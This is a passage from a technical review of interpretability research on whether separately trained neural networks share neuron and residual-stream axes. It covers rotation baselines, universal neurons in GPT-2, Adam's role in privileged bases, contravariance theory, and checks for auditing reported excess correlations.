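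In the 2026 journal version of that study, De Varda and colleagues also compare the native basis with a ceiling, which they estimate by searching for the rotation that maximizes the match. They report that the native basis comes much closer to this ceiling in human perceptual cortex and convolutional networks than in the language models they studied, where they looked outside the MLP layers. An excess correlation shows only how far the native score is above the floor, the score of a random rotation. If the floor is 0.2 and the native score is 0.3, the excess is 0.1 whether the best rotation would score 0.32 or 0.8, but in the second case the native axes are still far from the axes on which the networks agree most.

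#### Whether shared axes help performance

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes that networks tend to share are also better for the task. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, of which 100 used the AlexNet architecture and 80 used a smaller one. Besides learning to classify, each network had to maximize or minimize the soft-matching score between one of its layers and the corresponding layer of a reference network. At every layer, the networks that maximized the score were significantly more accurate than those that minimized it, and the difference grew with depth.

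They interpret this as evidence that certain axes improve performance when a nonlinearity acts on them. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. The soft-matching score also depends on whether the two layers represent the same information, so a network that minimizes it may have to give up useful features altogether. A better control would be to train networks to match a randomly rotated copy of the reference layer, which has the same geometry but different axes.

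### Meaning and importance within one network

An excess correlation alone provides no evidence about interpretability. The two neurons in the earlier example, which each respond to both cat faces and cars, have a large excess correlation even though neither represents a single concept. A neuron that responds only to cat faces may have no counterpart.

Rotation tests of interpretability have a longer history and involve only one network. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared images that strongly activate single units with images that strongly activate random mixtures of units. They saw no difference in how meaningful the units and mixtures looked. *Network Dissection*, a 2017 study led by David Bau, scored units against labelled visual concepts and gradually rotated the basis. The original units matched the concepts better than the rotated ones did. Bird cites the two studies on opposite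 sides of the debate and sees an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency to represent concepts with dedicated neurons.

The different measures may explain much of the disagreement. For almost any direction, the images that activate it most are likely to share something a viewer can name, so looking at top images is a lenient test. A score against labelled concepts also penalizes a unit for being inactive on images that contain the concept. Neither test involves a second network, so the results aren't evidence for or against convergence.

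A neuron can also matter in its own network whether or not other networks have one like it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average activations.

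About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the full model's preference almost perfectly, and fixing those 200 removed nearly all of it. The smallest set the researchers could find using features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to provide better units than neurons, was about the same size.

Arora and colleagues also compared neuron activations with the output of the MLP layer, after its last weight matrix has mixed the neurons. Circuits built from these outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from the activations. They suggest that the nonlinearity privileges the neuron axes but not the output axes. The result fits that explanation, but the outputs also differ from the activations in number and in what they represent. Rotating the activations themselves and tracing the circuit again would be a cleaner test of whether the neuron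 axes are privileged.

This study used no second network, so we don't know how many of the 200 neurons also appear in other models. Its results would hold even if none did. We can learn a lot from these neurons about how Llama chooses between "is" and "are", but we would need a separate test before expecting to find them in another model.

### Whether hard tasks force neurons to match

The studies so far show some convergence but don't explain it. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue mathematically that convergence follows from the difficulty of the task. They start from an informal principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them can differ less.

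They define two kinds of alignment for the values that enter a layer's nonlinearity. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns one network's values into the other's without losing any dimensions. They are strongly aligned if each axis in one network equals a single axis in the other, apart from scale. Rotating one network's values always preserves weak alignment but can break strong alignment.

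The central theorem derives strong alignment at a layer from weak alignment at that layer and the next. A two-neuron layer with ReLU shows how this works:

1. In network A, the values z₁ and z₂ enter ReLU. The next layer's values are sums of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂), so their slope changes abruptly where z₁ = 0 and where z₂ = 0.
2. In network B, the values are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The two networks are weakly aligned at this layer, but B's slope changes lie along the lines z₁ = −z₂ and z₁ = z₂.
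3. An affine map cannot create, move or remove an abrupt change of slope.
4. The next layers of A and B therefore can't be weakly aligned. If they are, B's axes must agree with A's.

This applies only to axes that the network uses. A ReLU neuron counts as used only if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. If a layer of width d needs at least m used axes for the network to reach a given level of performance, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the layer's axes match. For example, if a task needs 3,000 of a layer's 4,096 neurons, at least 73% of the layer's neurons must have exact counterparts.

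A second theorem extends the argument backwards through the network, in what the researchers call zippering. If two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer compared, and no layer contains redundant units, strong alignment spreads to the earlier layers one by one. The exceptions form a set of measure zero among all possible parameters, but whether training tends to land on them is an open question.

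Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of AlexNet-like networks from different seeds in which linear maps between the networks worked well before each nonlinearity and much less well after it. The match between networks repeatedly worsened and recovered from layer to layer, as one would expect if the nonlinearities substantially change the activations along axes that are not fully aligned across networks.

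#### How much error the theory tolerates

Real networks never match exactly, so the paper also derives approximate versions. For zippering, let e be the error at the last layer and L the factor by which each step backwards can magnify an error. The share of axes that match with accuracy of at least θ, k layers back, is then at least

1 − e²·L^(2k) / ((1 − θ)²·d)

if L is the same at each step. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate L for actual architectures. For illustration, take L = 2, an accuracy of 0.9 and a typical error of 0.01 per unit, so that e²/d = 0.0001.

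| Layers back, k | Guaranteed share of matching axes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | none |

The guarantee disappears after four layers, even if the error at the end is very small. Real axes could still match there, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to expect it.

#### The theory and the GPT-2 results

GPT-2 seems to suit the theory in several respects. The models share a task and architecture, and predicting text is hard. The theory covers MLP neurons in transformers, though it does not predict matching axes in the residual stream. The main theorems are for ReLU and softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the researchers expect the argument to extend to GELU. They also guess that m/d is "moderate or high" in many real networks, because larger language models keep improving and so seem to use their extra units.

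If the theorems' conditions held exactly, a large share of GPT-2's neurons would have near-perfect counterparts in the models trained from other seeds, and those neurons would pass the excess threshold unless their baselines were about 0.5 or higher. Only 1 to 5% of neurons pass, so although the theorems may be correct, at least one of their conditions must fail badly in these models.

Part of the gap could come from how neurons are compared. The theory concerns values before the nonlinearity, while Gurnee and colleagues correlated activations after it, where networks from different seeds tend to be less similar. For ReLU, a neuron's mirror image also counts as a match in the theory, because z and −z cross zero in the same place. After ReLU, the two neurons correlate at about −0.47 if z is normally distributed with mean zero, so a search for the highest signed correlation would miss the pair.

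I don't expect these differences to account for more than 90% of neurons, and two conditions of the theory look more doubtful. One is weak alignment. The approximate guarantees need very small errors, but two language models can predict text about equally well even when the linear maps between their layers leave a lot of variance unexplained. The other is the absence of redundant units. GPT-2-medium has so many near-duplicate neurons that it is unlikely to be close to the smallest network that could do the same job.

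Another possibility is that m/d is low. A layer that needs only 2% of its neurons would satisfy the theorem with a 2% match. This would fit the comparisons of Pythia models, in which the share of matched neurons fell as the models grew, but it would contradict the guess that m/d is moderate or high. Because m/d could be low, no pass rate can count against the theorem until someone measures m independently. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring it by narrowing or pruning layers and retraining. For GPT-2, one could train several seeds at a range of MLP widths and find the narrowest that still reaches the same loss. If the theory explains convergence in language models, the pass rate should rise steeply as the layers approach that width.

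## The rotation test in the residual stream

MLP neurons are an easy place to look for special axes because GELU acts on each neuron separately. No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream, the vector to which each transformer layer adds its output. Each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation just as those of the linear network described earlier could. By this argument, the residual stream's axes should be no more special than any other directions, and they should match those of another model no better than randomly rotated axes do. If they do match better, something other than an elementwise nonlinearity must be responsible.

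### Outliers on single axes

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from an observation by Tim Dettmers that conflicts with this argument. He found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any of the others. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would spread over all d coordinates and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each, which is less than 3% in a model with 1,280 coordinates.

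They found similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. Over a batch of about 131,000 tokens, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached an absolute value above 6. They also measured kurtosis, which needs no cut-off. They calculated it across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged over tokens, whereas the kurtosis in earlier sections was that of one unit across many tokens. If features point in random directions, the coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution and the kurtosis is 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same vectors at random.

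One possible cause was LayerNorm, the step that normalizes the residual stream before each layer. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and rescales each coordinate separately, so it depends slightly on the axes. Another was rounding error, which might make it useful to keep large and small features on separate coordinates. The researchers trained three modified models to test these explanations:

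| Change during training | Performance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| A normalization step that treats all directions alike | same as before | still high, perhaps higher |
| One fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all layers | same as before | about 3 in the residual stream, high in the coordinates that the layers read |
| A different random rotation at every read and write | same as before | about 3 in the residual stream, slightly raised in the coordinates that the layers read |

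They also rotated the weights of a finished model, which changed its loss much less than changing the seed does. Transformers apparently don't need special residual-stream axes to work well. The outliers appear in whatever coordinates the layers' weights use, and they are large only when all layers use the same coordinates. The researchers therefore suspected that the optimizer, Adam, causes the outliers, but they did not consider this proved.

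### How Adam singles out axes

Adam divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so on the first step only the sign of each gradient is left. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ignoring the overall minus sign, gradient descent moves in the direction (3, 1) and Adam in the direction (1, 1). If we describe the same two weights with axes turned by 45 degrees, as in the earlier two-neuron example, the gradient becomes (2.83, 1.41). Adam again moves by (1, 1), but in the original coordinates this step is (1.41, 0). Adam's direction has changed by 45 degrees even though the loss and the starting point are the same, while gradient descent takes the same step in both cases.

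*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that reordering the axes or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, but a general rotation does. In one experiment, two copies of a transformer started as exactly the same function but had different rotations inside their attention heads. Under gradient descent the copies stayed indistinguishable, but under Adam they diverged from the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that determine attention differed by 56%.

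Caples and Neuhaus (2024) provide the most direct test of Adam's role in the residual stream in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which does not depend on the choice of axes. The second run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) also supports the explanation that Adam causes the privileged basis. Its modified optimizer, OrthoAdam, applies orthogonal transformations during training and effectively eliminates the outliers.

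This is strong evidence that Adam privileges the residual stream's axes, at least in small models. But each of these kurtosis measurements covers a single model, and testing whether the axes also converge requires comparing models.

### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues made that comparison with 12 language models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, two LLaMA-3.2 models, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia-160M and three sizes of Mamba, which is not a transformer. They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed, which makes 12 pairs.

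The models read 627 English sentences. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors over the tokens, leaving out a few tokens with extreme activations. Then, for two layers at a similar relative depth:

1. They divided the sentences into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. For each axis of one model, they found the axis of the other with the highest absolute correlation on the training sentences.
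3. They calculated the correlation of each chosen pair on the test sentences, reversing its sign if the training correlation was negative.
4. They averaged these correlations over all axes, over four depths and over both directions of comparison.
5. They repeated the procedure with ten random rotations of the model whose axes they were searching.

Scoring on held-out sentences matters much more here than in a study with 100 million tokens. With 376 training sentences and 768 candidate axes, an axis unrelated to all the candidates would still have a best absolute correlation of about 0.17 on average. On new sentences, its correlation with that chance match would average zero.

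The researchers also standardized each axis, apparently before rotating, which keeps the outlier coordinates from dominating the rotated units.

The native axes scored 0.27 on average and the fully rotated ones 0.25. The difference was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. It was positive in all 12 pairs and nearly the same at all four depths. The score declined steadily as the researchers rotated the axes further. The two Pythia-160M seeds had the highest native score, 0.30, but their drop after rotation was similar to that of the other pairs. Their additional similarity therefore seems to come mostly from shared geometry.

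Consistency across 12 pairs is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because every pair includes Pythia-160M. GPT-2 and LLaMA, for example, were never compared with each other. An unusual feature of Pythia-160M could therefore affect all 12 results. The reported p-value of 0.0005 is the lowest this test can produce with 12 pairs, and its calculation assumes that the pairs are independent.

#### Brains and linguistic features

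The other comparisons make it less likely that the result is a peculiarity of one model. De Varda and colleagues matched the axes of each of the 12 models to small volumes of tissue in the brain's language network, using scans of people reading the same sentences. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, with a drop for every model in both. With signed instead of absolute matching, the second result became marginal, which the researchers attribute to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model.

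They also matched axes to linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an invented word has the right ending and how pleasant a word's meaning is. The average advantage of the native axes ranged from 0.018 to 0.054 across five groups of features. The advantage was positive in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the group. When they trained linear readouts to predict these features, the weights were also concentrated on fewer axes in the native basis than after random rotations.

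#### The gap during training

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so de Varda and colleagues could follow the gap between native and rotated scores over time. They compared two seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the gap averaged 0.003 and did not differ significantly from zero. By the end it averaged 0.014, ranging from 0.009 to 0.017 across the five sizes. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps.

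We would expect a gap near zero in untrained models if the architecture has almost no preference for particular axes. The later increase is evidence that training creates such a preference. It also fits the explanation based on Adam, though these models don't allow a comparison with another optimizer.

The curves also show why a study should not track the native score alone. In the four larger sizes, that score peaked between about 500 and 2,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered, which could be mistaken for the axes diverging. The rotated score did much the same, while the gap between the two scores slowly grew.

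De Varda and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers could explain why the same axes recur. Adam scales the update for each MLP output weight separately, which might lead a residual-stream axis to take most of its input from a few neurons. If those neurons have counterparts in other models, the axis would be somewhat similar across models too. Nobody has tested this yet, but one could check whether the best-matched residual-stream axes receive their input mainly from universal neurons.

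### What a gap of 0.021 means

A gap of 0.021 is about 8% of the native score, so replacing Pythia-160M's axes with random ones would hardly change the average match. The result is good evidence that the axes aren't completely arbitrary, but it gives little reason to expect that any particular axis has a close counterpart in another model.

The average also doesn't reveal how the gap is distributed. In a model with 768 axes, any of these patterns would produce an average of about 0.021:

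| Axes with an advantage | Advantage of each | Other axes |
|---|---|---|
| all 768 | 0.021 | none |
| 161 | 0.10 | no advantage |
| 23 | 0.70 | no advantage |

No axis would be worth interpreting on its own in the first case, while in the last, 23 axes would far exceed the usual threshold for universal neurons. The outlier coordinates could plausibly form such a group, since every model seems to have at most a few dozen of them and Adam gives them an unusual role. A list of the gaps for individual axes would show which case holds.

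Sampling noise may have an effect in the other direction. With only 376 sentences for choosing matches, the search will sometimes select an axis that correlated better by chance than the true counterpart did. This lowers the native score and probably shrinks the gap, so a larger sample might give a higher figure.

### The best-fitting rotation as a ceiling

To estimate the ceiling described earlier, de Varda and colleagues searched for the best rotation by gradient descent, starting from the native basis and raising the score on the training sentences. They kept the rotation that scored best on the validation sentences and measured its final score on the test sentences.

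The best-fitting rotation beat the native basis for all 12 models on every target, by a large margin for other models and linguistic features and by a smaller one for brains. Using all the tissue volumes in the language network, the scores in the two brain experiments were:

| | Random | Native | Best-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second experiment | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

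In both cases, the native axes are about a third of the way from the floor to the ceiling. De Varda and colleagues call such axes "partially canonical", meaning they are neither arbitrary nor the axes on which the systems agree most.

The best-fitting rotations, which set the ceiling for linguistic features, reached average correlations between 0.59 and 0.78, and a single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did almost as well. But those tasks involve only 23 labels or ratings, and even the smallest models have 768 axes, so a rotation can turn 23 axes towards the directions that best predict the labels and leave the other 745 free. The high scores therefore show mainly that the features can be read linearly from the residual stream, which would also be true of any rotated version.

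Matching another model is a harder test because hundreds of axes need a good match at once. A large gap to the ceiling here means the two models share much more than comparing their native axes shows. The actual ceiling may be higher, because fitting the 294,528 free angles of a 768-axis rotation to 376 sentences will capture some noise that doesn't carry over to the test sentences.

### Is the rotation between two seeds random?

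McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by a uniformly random rotation. The evidence comes from nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has 512 residual-stream axes, and from a much smaller model trained on a bracket-matching task.

The study began with a failure of sparse autoencoders. When McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed to the activations of another, its reconstructions were worse than simply predicting the mean in most layers. To correct for the different axes, McCann recorded both models' activations on the same text and found the rotation R that minimizes

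‖A₂R − A₁‖

where A₁ and A₂ hold the centred activations, with one row per token, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is known as an orthogonal Procrustes fit. After the rotation, the autoencoder explained between 85% and 99% of the variance.

That result is useful in practice, but it's weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the small model, the autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction may therefore require little more than aligning the highest-variance directions. Individual autoencoder features matched less well after rotation, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.44 in Pythia.

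#### Tests that identical axes would pass

McCann then asked whether R looks like a random rotation. The first check was its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every axis where it is. For d axes,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·(sum of R's diagonal entries)

The diagonal entries of a random rotation average zero, so the expected distance for 512 axes is √1024 = 32.00. Across 56 combinations of seeds and layers, the measured average was 31.99.

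This check would miss even a perfect match between axes. If two models have identical axes in a different order, R is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column. A random permutation leaves one axis in place on average, so its distance from the identity is about √1022 = 31.97.

The second check used R's eigenvalues. Any rotation consists of turns in separate planes, and the eigenvalues encode the angles of those turns as points on a circle. For a large random rotation, the points are spread almost evenly. McCann compared the 28,672 measured angles with those of simulated random rotations, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027 and the p-value was 1.000. Each of the 56 rotations also gave a p-value of about 1.000 when tested separately.

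Such p-values are a warning sign, because if the test's assumptions held and the rotations were random, the 56 p-values would be spread between 0 and 1. The test assumes independent points, but the eigenvalues of random rotations repel each other. *The Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (Meckes, 2020) explains that for unitary matrices, which are closely related to rotations, n eigenvalues are typically within about √(log n)/n of an even spread, compared with 1/√n for n independent points. The test is calibrated for far more irregularity than random rotations have, so it would miss many real departures from randomness.

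The eigenvalue test would also miss axes that are identical but in a different order. *The distribution of eigenvalues of randomized permutation matrices* (Najnudel and Nikeghbali, 2010) describes how a permutation's eigenvalues depend only on its cycles. A cycle of 100 axes contributes 100 evenly spaced eigenvalues. A random permutation of 512 axes has about seven cycles, and the largest deviation of its eigenvalues from an even spread would be around 0.01. The test needs a deviation of about 0.06 to reject randomness at the usual 5% level. Since it can't detect a perfect match between reordered axes, it can't detect the weak one that de Varda and colleagues report.

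#### The check that could detect a weak match

McCann's third check does bear on the question. It measures R's distance from the closest permutation P instead of from the identity:

‖R − P‖² = 2d − 2·(sum of the entries of R that P selects)

A closer match between axes produces larger entries in R and a smaller distance. The measured distance was 29.6, varying by about 0.03. McCann attributes the difference from 32.0 entirely to the search for the best permutation, which would find some large entries in any random matrix. In a post about the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann repeats this argument and invites readers to scrutinize in particular the claim that the rotation is uniformly random.

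The paper doesn't report the distance for simulated random rotations, but we can estimate it. If the axes within each model are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the entries of R are the correlations between the two models' axes, and we can also estimate how much a weak match would lower the distance.

| Average advantage over random axes | Closest permutation | Closest permutation, with sign flips allowed |
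|---|---|---|
| none | 29.87 | 29.71 |
| 0.014 | 29.63 | 29.47 |
| 0.021 | 29.51 | 29.35 |

McCann's figure of 29.6 is slightly below the estimate for random rotations in either column. If the search allowed only ordinary permutations, an average advantage of 0.014 would produce a figure close to this. If it also allowed sign flips, a smaller advantage would be enough. These estimates are rough, and real residual streams have correlated axes with very unequal variances, so the estimates are not evidence that McCann's models have matching axes. However, the data are compatible with a weak match. Running the same search on a few hundred simulated rotations would provide a proper reference.

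The fit may also make R look more random than the actual relationship between the models. Directions with little variance hardly affect the fitting objective, so small differences between the models can determine R in those directions.

The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the native residual-stream axes of separately trained models are far from identical and that a fitted rotation reveals much more similarity. De Varda and colleagues measured the remaining agreement between axes directly, against a random baseline, and found a small positive value. Their training curves include two seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the size that McCann studied. I would trust their direct measurement more on how much the axes agree.

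### Comparison with MLP neurons

The gap of 0.021 is an average over all axes, while the threshold of 0.5 for universal neurons is a cut-off for single neurons. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons converge far more than residual stream axes, though they may well do so.

If 1.27% of a model's neurons had an excess correlation of 0.6 and the rest had none, the pass rate would equal that of GPT-2-medium, but the average excess would be 0.008, less than half the residual stream's 0.021. Conversely, if every axis of a residual stream had an excess of 0.021, none would be universal.

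The studies also differ in how they obtained their correlations:

| | Gurnee and colleagues | De Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | MLP neurons after GELU | residual-stream coordinates |
| Text | 100 million tokens | 627 sentences |
| One observation | one token | the average over a sentence |
| Candidates | neurons in all layers | axes in one layer at a similar depth |
| Choice of match | highest signed correlation | highest absolute correlation |
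| Scoring | on the same text | on held-out sentences |
| Main result | share of neurons above 0.5 | average over all axes |

Averaging over a sentence could make a particularly large difference. Suppose a sentence's topic accounts for 10% of an axis's variance and the individual tokens account for the rest, independently of each other. Averaging over 12 tokens divides the token-level variance by 12, which raises the topic's share to 57%. Many universal neurons in GPT-2 respond to one particular word or letter, and averaging weakens that kind of signal.

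A fair comparison would score the MLP neurons and residual-stream axes of the same models on the same tokens, with the same number of candidates. It should report both the average excess and its distribution, because the residual stream could have a higher average while the MLP layers contain nearly all the close matches.

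## Judging a reported excess: checks and a worked audit

An excess correlation is the difference between two maxima, so an error in either one changes the excess. Readers can't detect such an error from the excess alone. Six checks can catch these errors, and a study of GPT-2-small during training shows how much the checks matter.

### Six checks

#### 1. Report the match and the baseline separately

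The excess alone doesn't show whether a neuron failed because of a weak match or a high baseline. A best match of 0.95 with a baseline of 0.60 gives an excess of 0.35, and so does a best match of 0.40 with a baseline of 0.05.

In a scatter plot with each neuron's baseline on the horizontal axis and its best match on the vertical axis, the excess threshold is a diagonal line. Neurons with good matches but high baselines appear below the line in the upper right. If there are many of them, the low pass rate is partly due to the layer's geometry.

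The plot also helps explain changes in excess over time. Suppose a neuron's best match stays at 0.70 while its baseline falls from 0.25 to 0.18, perhaps because the neuron has become sparser. Its excess rises from 0.45 to 0.52, so it now counts as universal, although its counterpart is no closer than before. On the plot, this neuron moves left, while a neuron whose counterpart has become closer moves up.

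#### 2. Repeat the random rotation

The baseline varies from one random matrix to the next, so a neuron near the threshold can pass with one matrix and fail with another. Researchers should average each neuron's baseline over several independent rotations and report the standard deviation.

Repeated rotations also make a significance test possible, using the Monte Carlo p-value:

p = (1 + number of random draws at least as extreme) / (number of draws + 1)

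For example, if three of 99 rotations give an average best match at least as high as the native basis does, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the native result would be one more random draw if the native axes were arbitrary. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.5 with one rotation and 0.05 with 19.

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 draws for a different kind of baseline. They trained small networks, each with one layer of 4,096 neurons, on artificial clustered data. Each cluster had a direction that identified it and one or more directions that determined the correct output within it. They called a neuron specialized if its incoming weights pointed almost entirely along the directions of a single cluster. Between 16% and 95% of the neurons that contributed most to the output were specialized,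 depending on the data and the nonlinearity.

To find out how many neurons would be specialized by chance, they split each neuron's weights into a part that reads the cluster's identity and a part that reads the information for predicting the output. They gave each part a new random direction but kept its length, and left any weights on irrelevant inputs unchanged. Each neuron kept the same balance between the parts but no longer favoured a particular cluster. None of the 5,000 random versions of any trained network had as high a percentage of specialized neurons as the network itself, so p was 1/5001 (about 0.0002) in every comparison.

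This is strong evidence of specialization, but random orientation isn't a substitute for rotating activations. Abedsoltan and colleagues randomly reoriented each neuron's incoming weights separately and compared them with directions known from the design of the data. A rotated baseline applies one matrix to a whole layer's activations, which preserves the layer's geometry, and compares the rotated activations with a neuron in another network. Of the two, only the rotated baseline tests whether neurons recur across networks.

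Their test also used a single percentage for each network. Testing every neuron separately would be much harder. With 36,864 neurons, as in GPT-2-small, about 1,800 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and reaching that threshold would require about 737,000 rotations.

#### 3. Choose and score matches on different tokens

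With millions of tokens, chance hardly affects the best match of a frequently active neuron, but it affects rarely active neurons more. A neuron that fires on one token in a million fires about five times in a sample of 5 million, and all five tokens may come from the same unusual document. If a neuron in the other network also fires five times, three of them on the same tokens, the two correlate at about 0.6. The rotated baseline for such a sparse neuron is usually close to zero, so three shared tokens would be enough for it to pass the threshold.

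The remedy is to choose each match on one set of documents and score it on another, and to do the same for the rotated units. The correlation of a lucky match will then drop sharply on the new text. Splitting by document matters because tokens from the same document are related. For the same reason, de Varda and colleagues held out whole passages when they compared language models with brains.

#### 4. Remove tokens with extreme activations

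A few tokens with huge activations can raise both the best match and the baseline. Suppose 500 tokens in a sample of 5 million are extreme, or one in 10,000. A neuron in network A has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens and jumps to 100 on the extreme ones. The jumps add 100²/10,000 = 1 to its variance, which is half of the new total.

Network B has a layer of 4,096 neurons that also have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens, where they are unrelated to A's neuron and to each other. If some of them jump to 100 on the same extreme tokens, each of these correlates with A's neuron at 0.5. The rotated baseline depends on how many of them jump:

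| Neurons in B that jump | Best match | Rotated baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| all 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.68 | −0.18 |

The baseline rises because a random mixture can add up the jumps of many neurons while their ordinary activations largely cancel. If all the neurons jump, the best mixture matches A's neuron better than any actual neuron does.

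Extreme tokens can also hide a real counterpart. Suppose 1,000 of B's neurons jump, and one of these correlates with A's neuron at 0.8 on ordinary tokens. Including the extreme tokens raises the best match from 0.80 to 0.90 and the baseline from about 0.05 to 0.62, so the excess falls from 0.75 to 0.28 and the neuron no longer passes.

If removing a tiny share of the tokens changes the match and the baseline a lot, extreme tokens are probably responsible. Researchers should choose which tokens to remove by the length of the layer's whole activation vector, not by the activation of the neuron they are scoring. A neuron for a rare word fires on very few tokens, and removing those tokens would remove the evidence that it has a counterpart in another model.

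#### 5. Run an untrained pair through the same pipeline

Two untrained networks have learned nothing, so their average excess should be close to zero. A clearly positive value means something other than training is producing an excess, such as the shape of the nonlinearity or a mistake in the code.

One possible mistake is to search all 98,304 neurons of GPT-2-medium but only the 4,096 rotated units of one layer. In the earlier example with 100 equal directions, this mismatch alone would produce an excess of 0.42 − 0.35 = 0.07. In a trained pair, the excess from this error would be easy to mistake for weak convergence.

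To test whether the code misses real matches, one can compare a trained network with a copy of itself whose neurons are in a different order. Every neuron that is ever active should have a best-match correlation of exactly 1. An untrained pair can't be used for this test.

#### 6. Show pass rates over a range of thresholds

A conclusion may hold only at the threshold the researchers chose. Suppose 2% of model A's neurons have an excess above 0.5 and 0.1% have an excess above 0.6, while the figures for model B are 1.5% and 1.4%. Model A has a larger share of universal neurons at a threshold of 0.5, but model B has a much larger share at 0.6, so their curves would cross on a graph of pass rate against threshold.

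### Auditing a study of GPT-2-small during training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* examines five GPT-2-small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of their training. The researchers calculated excess correlations on 5 million tokens from the Pile and reported these pass rates:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
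| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The increase doesn't depend on the threshold. Between the first and last checkpoints, the pass rate grew by 18% at a threshold of 0.4 and by about 20% at 0.5 and 0.6.

More than 80% of this growth happened before step 200,000 at every threshold, although the researchers describe it as steady. At the first checkpoint, the pass rate at the 0.5 threshold was already 83% of its value at the last checkpoint. Most universal neurons therefore emerged during the first quarter of training, which the study doesn't cover.

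The cause of the increase is also unclear, because the study doesn't report best matches and baselines separately. If every neuron's baseline had fallen by about 0.025 after step 100,000, the pass rate at 0.5 would have risen as much as it did, even if no neuron's best match had improved.

#### Which neurons count as universal

Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess over four comparison models before applying the threshold. The July 2025 version of *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* instead defines a neuron as universal if its excess is above 0.5 "for a model j", which gives a separate set of universal neurons for each of the four comparison models. Its pass rates are averages over the models, so a neuron could count toward them without having an average excess above 0.5 or passing all four comparisons.

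The invented months neuron from earlier, with differences of 0.61, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.35, would belong to three of the four sets.

The published pass rates are enough for a rough estimate of how each rule would change the count. Among universal neurons in GPT-2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found an average gap of 0.105 between the highest and lowest best match. If the excess in GPT-2-small varies about as much, its standard deviation across comparison models is about 0.05. Assuming that this variation is normally distributed, the counts at 300,000 steps would be:

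| Rule for a universal neuron | Pass rate | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 in all four comparisons | about 3.5% | about 1,300 |
| average excess above 0.5 | about 5.5% | about 2,000 |
| above 0.5 in one comparison, averaged over the four sets | 5.71% (reported) | 2,105 |
| above 0.5 in at least one comparison | about 8.2% | about 3,000 |

The study's rule and the averaging rule select similar numbers of neurons, though not exactly the same ones. Requiring a neuron to pass in all four comparisons would remove more than a third of them.

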